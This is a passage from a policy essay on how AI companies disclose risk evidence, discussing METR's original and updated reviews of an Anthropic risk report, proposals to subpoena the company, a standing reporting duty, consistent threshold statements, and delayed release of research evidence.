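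Readers also benefit from seeing what a reviewer thought before the company responded. METR (2026) published both its original review of Anthropic's February report and an updated one that anticipated the company's corrections, and advised people to read the original. In the original, METR wrote that without later evidence it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. If METR had published only the updated review, readers would have had more trouble seeing how weak the company's first argument was.

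In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing alarming information, provided that it has not silently left out the worst. Only someone entitled to see the full records could confirm that it has not. After METR's assessment, Mowshowitz urged Congress to obtain the unredacted version and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would get around the company's control over the evidence, but it would produce only one set of documents and might make other companies reluctant to let evaluators in voluntarily. A standing duty to report would treat all companies alike and not penalise the one that had disclosed the most.

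Such a duty would also make it harder to give different audiences different impressions. A company can stress to investors how much AI contributes, and to regulators how much people still control, without writing anything false. Anthropic's statements of 9 and 10 November show how easily this could happen even without intent to mislead, since someone who read only the system card would have thought that the threshold was still ahead. One advantage of prospectuses as a source is that investors can sue over important omissions as well as false statements, which gives a company a reason to mention a threshold it is merely close to. Regulators could get a similar effect by requiring one dated statement of where the company stands on each threshold, with the range of uncertainty, and requiring every other document to match it.

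Secrets about AI research also become less valuable with time, so the public could see more of the evidence later. A company might give its full figures to an auditor and the government each quarter, publish a range for the progress multiplier immediately, and release the detailed evidence a year later. The delay would protect current methods, and the planned release would make it riskier for the company to skew the range it publishes. But the public would have to rely on the auditor for that year, and if research were moving at twice its earlier pace, the evidence would be out of date by as much progress as used to take two years.
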